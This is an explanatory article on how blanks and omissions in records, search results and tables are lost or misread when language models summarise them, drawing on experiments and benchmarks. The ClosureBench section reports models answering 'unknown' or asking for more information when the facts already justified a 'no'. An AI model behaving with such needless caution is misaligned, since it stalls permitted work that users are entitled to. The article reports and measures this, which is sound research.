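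A table's field names work much like the list of nine, reminding readers what there is to know before they form an opinion. A paragraph is more like the three-feature description, so a reader who knows little about the subject may take its contents as a guide to what matters.

The evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings. In the 1992 experiment, people were about as confident with few facts as with many. In the 2003 experiments, people who were not reminded of the missing features were slightly more confident than those who were, but the differences were not significant.

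Some evidence points the other way. In Johnson and Levin's *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people rated televisions less favourably the more information was missing from the descriptions. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings with their own. People adjust for missing information when they judge several items described in different amounts of detail, because the fuller descriptions show them what the shorter ones lack, but they don't adjust when they judge one item alone. A doctor reading a single patient's summary usually has no fuller one to compare it with, although medical training should help, as knowledge of cameras did.

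### What silence implies

Readers may also notice that a summary omits something and draw the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers are cooperative. One rule he thought such speakers follow, the maxim of *quantity*, is to give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires, and no more. Listeners can therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice called such conclusions, which go beyond the literal meaning of the words, *conversational implicatures*.

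Applied to the kidney test in the invented record, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The summary is supposed to include whatever might affect treatment.
2. A worrying or missing kidney result might affect treatment.
3. The writer has seen the record and would know about such a result.
4. The summary does not mention the kidneys.
5. So there is nothing about the kidneys that the doctor needs to know.

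This reasoning is sensible when the writer is a careful colleague, though people rarely go through the steps consciously. It fails if the writer didn't have the information or didn't select it with the reader's purpose in mind, and either could be true of a language model. If the software never passed the kidney field to the model, the reader can't infer anything about the patient from its omission. But the summary looks the same as one written by a colleague who checked and found no problem.

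A few words can cancel the implicature that a summary is complete. "The kidney result is still pending" cancels it for one field, and "this summary covers medicines only" cancels it for everything except medicines. An empty cell has a similar effect because it shows that somebody thought the field worth including and that the value is missing.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues think such reasoning explains part of their results, but not all. Participants may have assumed that the experimenters would give them only the most relevant facts. But experts would presumably have assumed the same, and they did not overrate the features in the description. The instructions also asked participants for the features they themselves considered most important, and for as many as eight, which implied that the description had not covered everything.

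Omission neglect and implicature can lead to the same mistake, but they may affect different readers. A medical student may never think about the kidneys, while an experienced doctor is more likely to think about them and may then take their absence from the summary as reassurance. If so, expertise protects against omission neglect but not necessarily against a misleading implicature. The experiments on cameras, bicycles and cars did not test this.

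None of these experiments gave one group a table and another group a machine-written summary of the same incomplete record, so the evidence for the third premise is indirect. It comes from charts and product descriptions, and many of the participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. Experiments that plant omissions in summaries and ask physicians to find them are closer to the real situation, but they test omissions rather than gaps. A direct comparison could still give a different result. For example, readers might skim the table and overlook a blank cell, but read the paragraph carefully and remember a sentence about the missing value.

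### How tables hide gaps

A table has a place for a missing value only if somebody created the row and column for it. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness* distinguishes between missing values, missing attributes and missing entities. In a table with one row per patient, these correspond to empty cells, missing columns and missing rows, and only the empty cells are visible.

A table may lack a column because nobody thought of it or because collecting the data would have cost too much. The paper's examples include software that doesn't log some user actions and surveys that leave out a question to protect privacy. The invented record has no field for alcohol, so its table doesn't show that the patient's alcohol intake is unknown, though a well-informed writer might have mentioned this.

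Rows can go missing when a fitness tracker loses its connection, or when a patient never registers at a clinic. They can also disappear when someone groups the data. The paper describes a credit card whose customers are mostly aged 25 to 35 or 50 to 70. A table that counts customers by age group, with rows only for groups that have customers, would have no row for ages 35 to 50, so the bank might never ask why people of those ages don't want the card.

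Even a filled cell can hide a gap if it contains a list. The invented patient's entry under "medicine" is bisoprolol. If the patient also takes a painkiller that nobody entered, the cell still looks complete.

Tables can also use a number to mark a missing measurement, such as 0 or an impossible value like 9999. Suppose a patient has upper blood-pressure readings of 150, 142 and 146, and a fourth reading is missing. The three recorded readings average 146. If the missing reading is stored as 9999, the average becomes about 2,609, which is obviously wrong. If it is stored as 0, the average becomes 109.5, which is a more dangerous error because it looks like a normal blood pressure.

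Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd (2005), in *Visualizing Missing Data*, asked 30 people to interpret graphs with missing data, some of which plotted the missing values as zeros. According to Alsufyani and colleagues, the study found that people may not notice missing data when a default value takes its place, and may draw general conclusions from partial data even when they do notice. But Song and Szafir report that the differences between the study's displays were not significant. Their own line graphs provide clearer evidence that zeros mislead. People identified the half-hour with the higher average 81% of the time when the researchers estimated missing values from their neighbours, but 71% when the researchers replaced them with zeros.

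Software often removes incomplete records before anyone sees them. Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, note that most tools for exploring data plot only records with no missing values, which may bias the analysis. Analysts can also leave data out when they choose what to analyse. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness* gives the example of an analyst who looks for similar cars using four of the 100 attributes in a dataset. A table of the results would have four full columns and would not show that the other 96 were left out.

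Gaps can be hard to spot in a large table, even when each has its own empty cell. Nobody reads thousands of rows one by one, and a screen may show only a few columns at a time. Patterns among the blanks are even harder to see. If half the values are missing in each of two columns, chance alone would leave both blank in about a quarter of the rows. A much higher share might mean that a single fault affected both columns, but a reader scrolling through the table is unlikely to notice it. In *To Measure What Isn't There*, Fernstad, Alsufyani and colleagues (2025) propose measures that direct analysts to such patterns, and observe that few existing methods for visualizing missing data can handle large datasets.

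Tables therefore have the greatest advantage for something like the invented record, which has one patient and nine well-chosen fields that all fit on the screen.

### What a sentence can add to a blank

A blank cell shows that a value is missing but not why. A sentence can explain that the laboratory lost the sample on Tuesday and that a nurse will take another tomorrow. It can also describe a gap for which the table has no cell, such as the missing question about alcohol. A table can also give a reason, as the invented record does with "not asked" under smoking, but it needs words or codes to do so.

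News organizations face the same choice when they publish incomplete public data. Chalkbeat's *Showing what's not there* (2023), a guide from a US education newsroom, describes government datasets with suppressed figures, missing categories and, in bad cases, 1,600 columns with unclear names and no documentation. It advises that analysis and text are sometimes enough. A chart or table could make the data look more complete than they are, but a reporter can explain in the text what is missing.

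Users also seem to like having the explanation next to the gap. In the study by Eaton and colleagues, participants preferred a break in the line with an icon giving the reason for the missing values over a plain break or zeros. A 2014 experiment by Andreasson and Riveiro compared an empty space, a blurred area, and an empty space with an explanation. According to the summary in *To Explore What Isn't There* (Fernstad and Johansson, 2020), participants preferred the space with the explanation and were most confident in their decisions with it, but they also took more risks.

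## When "nothing recorded" can be reported as "no"

Anyone describing a blank has to decide how much they can infer from it. "No known allergies" was not a fair report of the invented heart patient's empty allergies field. But if a flight's passenger list doesn't include Maria Lopez, it is fair to write that she was not a passenger. The two sources differ in their *coverage*, the part of the world that a source is meant to record completely.

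### Closed and open worlds

The *closed-world assumption* treats anything missing from a database as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline's database that contains every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities.

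Reiter's second example has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C.

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| a | B |
| b | B |
| c | C |

Most people would say that c and d do not teach B, and the closed-world assumption gives this correct answer from four rows. Under the open-world assumption the answer is an empty list, because the table doesn't rule out that c or d teaches B. To get c and d, someone would have to enter the eight teacher-student pairs who don't work together. In a real database, negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. A hospital would need to record every substance each patient is not allergic to.

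In return, it requires total knowledge of the subject. If the school doesn't know whether a teaches C, the missing row still becomes a "no". Reiter thought most applications met this requirement.

The assumption can also contradict the data. Suppose a patient is recorded as having reacted to either penicillin or ibuprofen, and nobody knows which. Neither reaction can be inferred from the record, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, even though one must be true if the record is correct. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a database containing only plain facts and simple if-then rules.

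SQL uses both the open-world and closed-world assumptions. It treats a null inside a row as open-world, giving the "maybe" of three-valued logic, but it treats a missing row as a closed-world "no". For example, a query for teachers with no row for student B returns c and d without any warning.

### Saying which part of a source is complete

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys this problem for large collections of facts such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Neither assumption suits these collections, because the closed-world assumption produces far too many "no" answers and the open-world assumption never produces one from positive facts alone. If a collection doesn't list Marie Curie as an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is that she wasn't one, and the open-world answer is "unknown".

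A *completeness statement* offers a middle way by naming the part of a source that is complete. Let K be the actual collection and K* an ideal one that contains every true fact in its domain. Let σ select some of the facts, such as everyone whom Curie advised. K is complete for σ if

σ(K) = σ(K*).

If an editor states that the list of people Curie advised is complete, a reader can infer that she did not advise Louis de Broglie, who isn't on it. The reader can't infer anything about her awards from that statement. The survey found such statements on IMDb, for the cast of a film, and on Wikipedia, for a list of Argentine Nobel laureates.

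A trustworthy total can also show whether a list is complete. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the collection contains two, or about 5% of them, so the absence of a particular award is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it. If the collection contained all 37, any award not on the list could be reported as one she didn't receive.

When nobody has provided such a statement or total, software may use a shortcut called the *partial completeness assumption*. If a field has at least one value, the software assumes that the field lists every value. This works well for birthplaces, since people have only one. It fails for the survey's sample entry on Curie, which lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and a Franklin Medal but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the software would falsely report that she never won the chemistry prize. If an allergy list's only entry were "latex",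 the shortcut would rule out a penicillin allergy.

Editors can also enter negatives one at a time. Wikidata has a "no value" entry for this, which it uses to record that Angela Merkel has no children, but the survey counted only about 20,600 such entries across more than 100 million items.

### The rule for a justified "no"

A source can be complete and still not answer the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact rule for this. Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything one would have to check to answer it, and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence does not contain the thing in question, the answer is

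- "no", if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E)
- "unknown" in every other case.

The symbol ⊆ means the first scope lies entirely within the second. The table applies the rule to three kinds of source, none of which contains the person, allergy or phrase being looked up. MLConf is a fictional conference from Min and colleagues.

| Source | Question | Complete for its own scope? | Contains the question's scope? | Answer |
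|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest of all passengers on flight 203 | Was Maria Lopez a passenger on flight 203? | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same manifest | Did she fly to Toronto that day? | Yes | No, there were other flights | Unknown |
| Empty allergies field | Does the patient have any known allergies? | Nothing shows that it is | Yes, if it is complete | Unknown |
| Index of all main-track papers at MLConf 2024 | Did a paper in any track have "calibrated retrieval" in its title? | Yes | No, there were other tracks | Unknown |
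| Index of all papers at MLConf 2024 | The same | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | The same | No | No | Unknown |

Whether a missing name supports a "no" can depend on how the question is worded. The manifest supports a "no" to whether Lopez was a passenger in row 12, because it covers passengers in every row. It doesn't support a "no" to whether she was on the plane, because she may have been crew. A summary that changes "not on the passenger list" to "not on board" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

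The allergies field fails the rule because nothing shows that anyone looked for allergies. HL7's *CodeSystem list-empty-reason* provides the code "nil known" for cases where someone did look. It records a clinician's judgment, after reasonable investigation, that there is nothing to put on the list. HL7 specifies that software must not assert this code merely for lack of other information.

Some systems define what an empty response means. According to the documentation for one of Oracle's health-record interfaces, an empty response to a query about allergies means "not asked". A model connected to that interface could correctly write that nobody has asked about allergies, but only if the developer had supplied that definition. The same empty response from another hospital's software might mean something else.

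Even a proper "no known allergies" covers only the allergies the patient is aware of, so it doesn't justify telling a doctor that the patient will not react to penicillin.

### Testing models with matched pairs

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test whether language models follow the rule. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of questions about invented student records, grant rules, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference papers. Both versions in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which don't include the thing asked about, and they differ only in what the evidence covers. "No" is correct when the evidence covers the whole question, and "unknown" is correct when the evidence is partial or is complete for a different scope.

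In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are attributed to the "master index" of the proceedings in one version and to the "highlights digest" in the other.

This design exposes a model that always gives the same answer. A model that always answers "unknown", or always answers "no", gets half the questions right but never both questions in a pair. The researchers therefore report two error rates. The *over-closure* rate is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no", and the *under-closure* rate is the share of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown".

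They tested Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemma-4-12B from Google with seven prompts. The plain prompt asked the model to classify the absence using only the evidence, and another added the rule. Three more each added one instruction to the rule: to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" if in doubt, or to review a first answer.

The last two prompts asked for a *certificate* instead of a direct answer. The model had to describe the question's scope, describe what the evidence covers and how completely, and then state whether the evidence is complete for the question. Software converted this last entry into "no" or "unknown". Each cell below gives the percentage of unsupported "no" answers, followed by the percentage of needless "unknown" answers.

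| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then review | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
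| Certificate, step by step | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

With the plain prompt, all three models erred more often towards "no". Qwen got both members right in 42.8% of pairs, Haiku in 47.6% and Gemma in 23.2%. The best prompt for each model raised these rates to between 71% and 80%.

Partial evidence caused more errors than evidence with the wrong scope. With the plain prompt, Haiku got 69.0% of pairs right when the second source was complete for another scope, such as the main track, but only 26.1% when it was partial. The models did worst when the evidence was partial and only the type of source implied this, as with the highlights digest. With the plain, rule, step-by-step rule and basic certificate prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in 0% to 27.9% of these cases. On the matching complete sources, they were right 82.4% to 100% of the time.

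The correct answers in this group depend on how one reads a few phrases. For example, Min and colleagues treat "system of record" as implying completeness, but a hospital might object that its own system of record is full of blanks. That objection doesn't explain most of the models' errors, which involved partial sources such as a highlights digest or an "activity feed". Few readers would expect those to contain everything.

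### Why prompting mostly moved the errors

To answer correctly, a model has to judge what the evidence covers and then decide how sure it must be before it answers "no". Telling the model to prefer "unknown" changes how sure it must be, but doesn't help it tell a complete source from a partial one. For example, when Qwen was told to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its unsupported "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%.

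Asking Qwen to review its answers had a similar effect on sources with implied coverage. Its accuracy on the partial ones rose from 19.9% to 57.7%, the highest for any model with any prompt, but its accuracy on the complete ones fell from 89.7% to 53.8%. It got both members right in only 14.4% of those pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The certificates suggest that judging coverage is the harder step. The first error was in the description of the evidence's coverage in 50.1% of Qwen's wrong certificates, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's. The certificates show only what the models reported, which may not match how they reached their answers.

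Adding the rule reduced both of Qwen's error rates, and step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal when the text described the coverage. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right when one source was complete and the other partial, first with the rule alone and then with reasoning added.

| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
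| States it ("this is the complete list") | 58.8 → 94.9 | 97.8 → 100 | 49.8 → 99.4 |
| Paraphrases it ("the official registry") | 70.0 → 97.1 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 42.8 → 99.4 |
| Implies it by the type of source | 9.6 → 8.7 | 10.6 → 15.1 | 0 → 6.4 |
| Mentions a complete source as a distraction | 39.7 → 33.3 | 57.1 → 75.6 | 40.7 → 61.5 |

If a text says "this is a partial list", a model has the information it needs to avoid reporting a missing item as "no", and reasoning helps it apply that rule. If the text says only "highlights digest", the model must first infer that the list is incomplete. If it takes the digest for a full list, even careful reasoning will lead it to report a missing item as "no".

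These models are small or mid-sized, and larger ones may do better. The main questions are also synthetic, so the researchers added 533 sets of questions about real conference proceedings and drug labels. Each set has a source that covers the whole question, one that is complete for part of it, and one that is not exhaustive.

For drug labels, the non-exhaustive source was the "Highlights" section, which includes a warning that it doesn't contain everything a prescriber needs. With the basic certificate prompt, all three models correctly answered "unknown" to at least 95% of the questions about that section. For proceedings, the non-exhaustive source was a selection of titles with no such warning. Qwen answered correctly for 91.7% of those selections, Haiku for 12.0% and Gemma for 1.9%.

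Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even those where it had the complete lists, so its "unknown" answers were not always justified.

### When the prompt states the coverage

Models can also be too cautious when they have explicit information about coverage. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, gave six models the same facts under three conditions: a closed world, an open world, and one in which the prompt listed the kinds of fact that were complete. In one example, a software service has passed its tests and may go live if it also has approval, but the facts include no approval. The right answer to whether the service may go live is "no" if the list of services that may go live is complete, and "unknown" otherwise.

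DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "unknown" every time the relevant kind of fact was not listed as complete. When it was listed as complete, they correctly answered "no" only 50% to 62% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

The mistakes also affected the models' actions. When the models had to choose between approving a request, denying it and asking for more information, the same three chose to ask in 21% to 23% of the cases where the facts already justified a denial. This is like continuing to ask about a patient's allergies after a nurse has recorded that there are none.

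Models showed opposite tendencies in the two tests, perhaps because ClosureBench uses formal rules and lists "unknown" as a possible answer, while CROWN-QA often requires models to infer coverage from ordinary language. The tests also used different models. Neither test alone shows that language models generally answer "no" too often or too rarely.

### Search results that look complete

Search tools raise the same problem when they return only some of the matches. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated office work. Many of the search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions mention the limit. In one failure, a model received five calendar events and answered as if there were no others. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 98% of the tasks, but leading models still occasionally mistake limited results for complete ones.

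Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied what a search tool revealed about its limits. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. An agent that sees only one and cancels it has in effect answered "no" to whether there is another. The researchers tested 36 earlier models and three recent ones, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the models went ahead across 16 such tasks.

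| What the search returns | Earlier models, average | Recent models, range |
|---|---|---|
| The first match, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

No model could have done well with the unmarked search. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a tool returns the same results whether there is one match or two, an agent can't be more careful in the second case until it asks the user. A warning about the tool's limit affected the recent models far more when it appeared beside the result than when it appeared in the tool's description.

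The note also stopped the recent models unnecessarily in most cases where only one reservation existed. "Others may exist" means only that the search might be incomplete, while a count shows whether it is. When the count was two, the recent models always opened the second record and never cancelled the first.

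## How a blank is lost between the database and the sentence

When a search returns only one of two reservations, the other never reaches the model. Blanks within a record can also be lost during the search, or at several later steps. After a query retrieves the record, it is usually cleaned. Software then converts it into text, and the model reads that text and writes the summary. The model can't report a blank that an earlier step removed unless it happens to know that the record should have had that field.

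### The query

Suppose the invented heart patient's hospital keeps test orders in one table and results in another. The kidney test has a row in the orders table but won't have one in the results table until the laboratory reports. If software fetches only the results, the model receives neither the name of the test nor the word "pending."

Queries that combine tables can lose whole patients. If the allergy table has one row per allergy, the invented patient has no row in it. This query is meant to list patients with their allergies:

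```
SELECT patients.name, allergies.substance
FROM patients JOIN allergies ON allergies.patient_id = patients.id
```

An ordinary join of the patient and allergy tables returns only patients with a match in both, so a patient with no allergy entry does not appear. A `LEFT JOIN` from the patient table keeps that patient and puts a null beside the name. A summary of the ordinary join's results might describe the allergies of "patients on the ward" but leave out everyone without an allergy entry.

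### Filling blanks before the model sees them

Many analysis programs can't handle a blank, so analysts often start by replacing missing values with estimates, which statisticians call *imputation*. With hospital data, a common choice is to *carry the last observation forward*, which Fleming and colleagues describe as copying a patient's latest value into the blanks that follow. If the invented patient's only earlier kidney result was 62 on Monday, this method would fill the later blank with 62.

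| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 62 | | Pending |
| After carrying forward | 62 | 62 | 62 |

A model that receives only the bottom row could reasonably write that kidney function has been stable for three days, though the hospital has measured it only once. The software would have filled the gap before the model received the data, so anyone who checked the summary against the model's input would find no error.

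The copied values can be many hours old. *Mind the Missing* (Kwon, Yoon and Lee, 2025) cites an analysis of 138,734 intensive-care admissions in which the median time between measurements was 10 hours for blood chemistry, including kidney tests, and 14 hours for blood counts. In one of the datasets the paper uses, which covers 38,803 patients, 94.9% of values are missing once the data are divided into regular time steps. If software filled every blank, the table would contain about 19 estimates for each real measurement.

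Developers still have a reason to fill blanks, because doing so can improve predictions. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to estimate patients' risk of dying in hospital. In one version of the prompt, they marked missing values as "nan" ("not a number") and explained the term. In the other, they filled the gaps by carrying earlier values forward. They scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a patient who died received a higher risk estimate than one who survived, so guessing scores 50%.

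| Patients | Blanks shown as "nan" | Blanks filled |
|---|---|---|
| 217 COVID-19 patients in Wuhan | 62.3% | 73.6% |
| 247 intensive-care patients in Boston | 60.8% | 62.7% |

The second difference could easily be chance, since only 31 of the Boston patients died. The first is large enough to explain why a developer would fill blanks by default. But AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the same filled table is a poor basis for a summary that should list outstanding tests. The model may also treat repeated values as a trend. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 treated three urea readings in a row as a sign of "stable kidney function".

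### Two ways to write a missing value

The next step is *serialization*, which converts a record or table into the text that a model reads. Ono and Lee (2024), in *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms*, describe two ways to treat an empty cell, skipping it or inserting a filler sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues make the same distinction between *implicit serialization*, which includes only the fields that have values, and *explicit serialization*, which includes every field and writes a placeholder such as "not measured" where a value is missing.

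Suppose the database stores a null for the invented patient's allergies, smoking and kidney test, and keeps the reasons in a separate column that the software doesn't fetch. Implicit serialization then produces this string:

```
Age: 67. Complaint: breathlessness. Blood pressure: 150/92.
Medicine: bisoprolol. Previous surgery: none.
Heart failure: provisional.
```

Explicit serialization produces this one:

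```
Age: 67. Complaint: breathlessness. Blood pressure: 150/92.
Medicine: bisoprolol. Previous surgery: none.
Allergies: not measured. Smoking: not measured.
Kidney function test: not measured.
Heart failure: provisional.
```

The first string looks like a complete patient record with six fields. A model that received it could disclose the three gaps only by inferring that a hospital would normally record those fields. The second string lists all three gaps but labels each one "not measured", which hides the differences between them. That label is wrong for a test whose result is due tomorrow, and it doesn't suit allergies, which staff ask about rather than measure. Software that also fetched the reasons could write "pending" and "not asked" instead.

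Careless serialization can even turn a blank into an unsupported "no". Many such programs are written in Python, which represents a null as `None` and prints it as the word "None". If the programmer forgets to check for nulls, the empty allergies field becomes "Allergies: None", in the same form as the recorded negative "Previous surgery: None". Loading data can cause the opposite error. Recent versions of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, treat the word "None" in a data file as a missing value by default, so that recorded negative becomes a blank.

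### What models do with "not measured"

A placeholder marks a gap in the model's input, but the model may still misinterpret the gap. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this with the records of 500 patients admitted to a coronary care unit as emergencies. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, used each patient's results from the first 48 hours to estimate the probability of death. Missing tests were informative for these patients, since a simple statistical model improved when the researchers added which tests were missing to its inputs.

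They scored the estimates by *log loss*. If the model gives a probability p of death, the loss is −ln p for a patient who dies and −ln(1 − p) for one who survives. For a survivor, an estimate of 10% gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 90% gives a loss of 2.30. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.69.

The researchers compared four prompts. One left out missing tests and another marked them "Not measured". The other two kept the placeholder and added an instruction. The open instruction was for the model to analyse why tests were missing and whether their absence might be informative. In the direct instruction, the researchers supplied the explanation that missing values "reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable".

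| Model size | Missing tests left out | "Not measured" | With open instruction | With direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The placeholder alone made almost no difference on average, although it raised the estimates for some patients and lowered them for others. The open instruction helped the smallest model and made the two largest worse. Only the direct instruction helped models of every size.

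The estimates may have improved because the models took into account which tests were missing, or because the instruction led them to lower their estimates for everyone, which would help if the estimates were too high to begin with. Kobayashi and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. The patients whose estimates improved tended to be those for whom the statistical model also improved when it was given information about which tests were missing. With the placeholder alone, the correlation between the two improvements was close to zero.

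Examples also helped the models use the placeholder. When the prompt included 50 other patients and their outcomes, the three smaller models did better with "Not measured" than without it. The difference was largest for the smallest model, whose loss was 0.60 with the placeholder and 0.84 without.

The direct instruction would be risky in a summary. In one sample response, the model wrote that the absence of three measurements "may reflect clinical stability or lack of active infection". A doctor could mistake this for a finding.

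The wording of the placeholder may also matter. Kwon and colleagues built a system that converts heart rates and other vital signs into a form that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can process. Wherever a reading was missing, the system inserted GPT-2's representation of the word "Missing". They then tried other words. The table shows the AUROC for two tasks.

| Word inserted | Predicting sepsis | Predicting death in hospital |
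|---|---|---|
| Missing | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Null | 87.2% | 75.4% |
| Apple | 86.1% | 72.6% |
| Engineering | 84.3% | 72.4% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 interprets "Missing" as a clear signal of missing data. The ranking of the words fits that conclusion, but in predicting death, "Null" scored much closer to "Apple" than to "Missing", even though it also means there is no value. For sepsis, the other words scored 2 to 5 points below "Missing", while scores for the same word varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs. Four words are too few to separate the effect of a word's meaning from that of its other properties, such as how common it is. A current model would probably recognize "null" as a missing value.

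### Finding what someone has removed

If a gap has no placeholder, the model has to detect that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this under favourable conditions. The model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and has to list exactly what is missing. If the original runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy runs 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121. The 4,302 test items are poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software), and a simple program could solve all of them.

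The score, F1, combines recall (R), the share of missing items that the model lists, with precision (P), the share of listed items that really are missing:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that copied the whole original would have perfect recall but low precision, so it would score poorly. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, none newer than the first half of 2025. The table shows six.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
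|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| o3-mini | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The same models are good at finding text that doesn't belong. Mixtral scored perfectly on a standard test that hides an out-of-place sentence in a text of similar length. For a closer comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests as often as they had deleted lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the pull requests. On average, their scores were 56.9% lower when they had to find deletions.

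The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect than insertions. A line about Hogwarts stands out in a Victorian poem even to a reader who has never seen the original, while finding a deletion requires comparing the two texts. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are deleted, several often come in a row, and the model can recite them as one passage. A record with one blank among dozens of filled fields is closer to the harder case.

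### Is attention the reason?

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k_i for every token it can draw on. The weight it gives to token i is

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d),

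where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and only tokens that are in the text have keys, so all the attention goes to something that is there. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy and therefore no key. The line is still in the original, so the model can read it, but nothing in the copy marks the place where it should be.

To test the idea, the researchers marked each deletion in the copy with a placeholder, either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

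| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The average gain over the six comparisons is 35.7% of the original score, or about 16 points. (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama have identical pull-request scores under both placeholders, which may be a copying error in the paper, so the exact average is a little uncertain.)

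*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of language models that grade clinical notes, treats this result as confirmation of the attention hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than that. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals how many passages are missing and where, which is much of the answer. The model then only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy what lies between them. Placeholders would also make the task easier for people, who don't read by computing attention keys. Fu and colleagues ran the models through the developers' interfaces and did not measure attention inside them. They call the result initial evidence and conclude that the lack of anything to attend to is at least one part of the problem.

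A later run of the benchmark suggests that attention does not always prevent a model from finding what is missing. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, had a coding agent rebuild the test and run it on Claude Sonnet 4, another 2025 model. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On pull requests it scored 44.7 with a prompt based on the original paper and 23.4 with a more generic one, mainly because it listed too many lines. With the first prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing.

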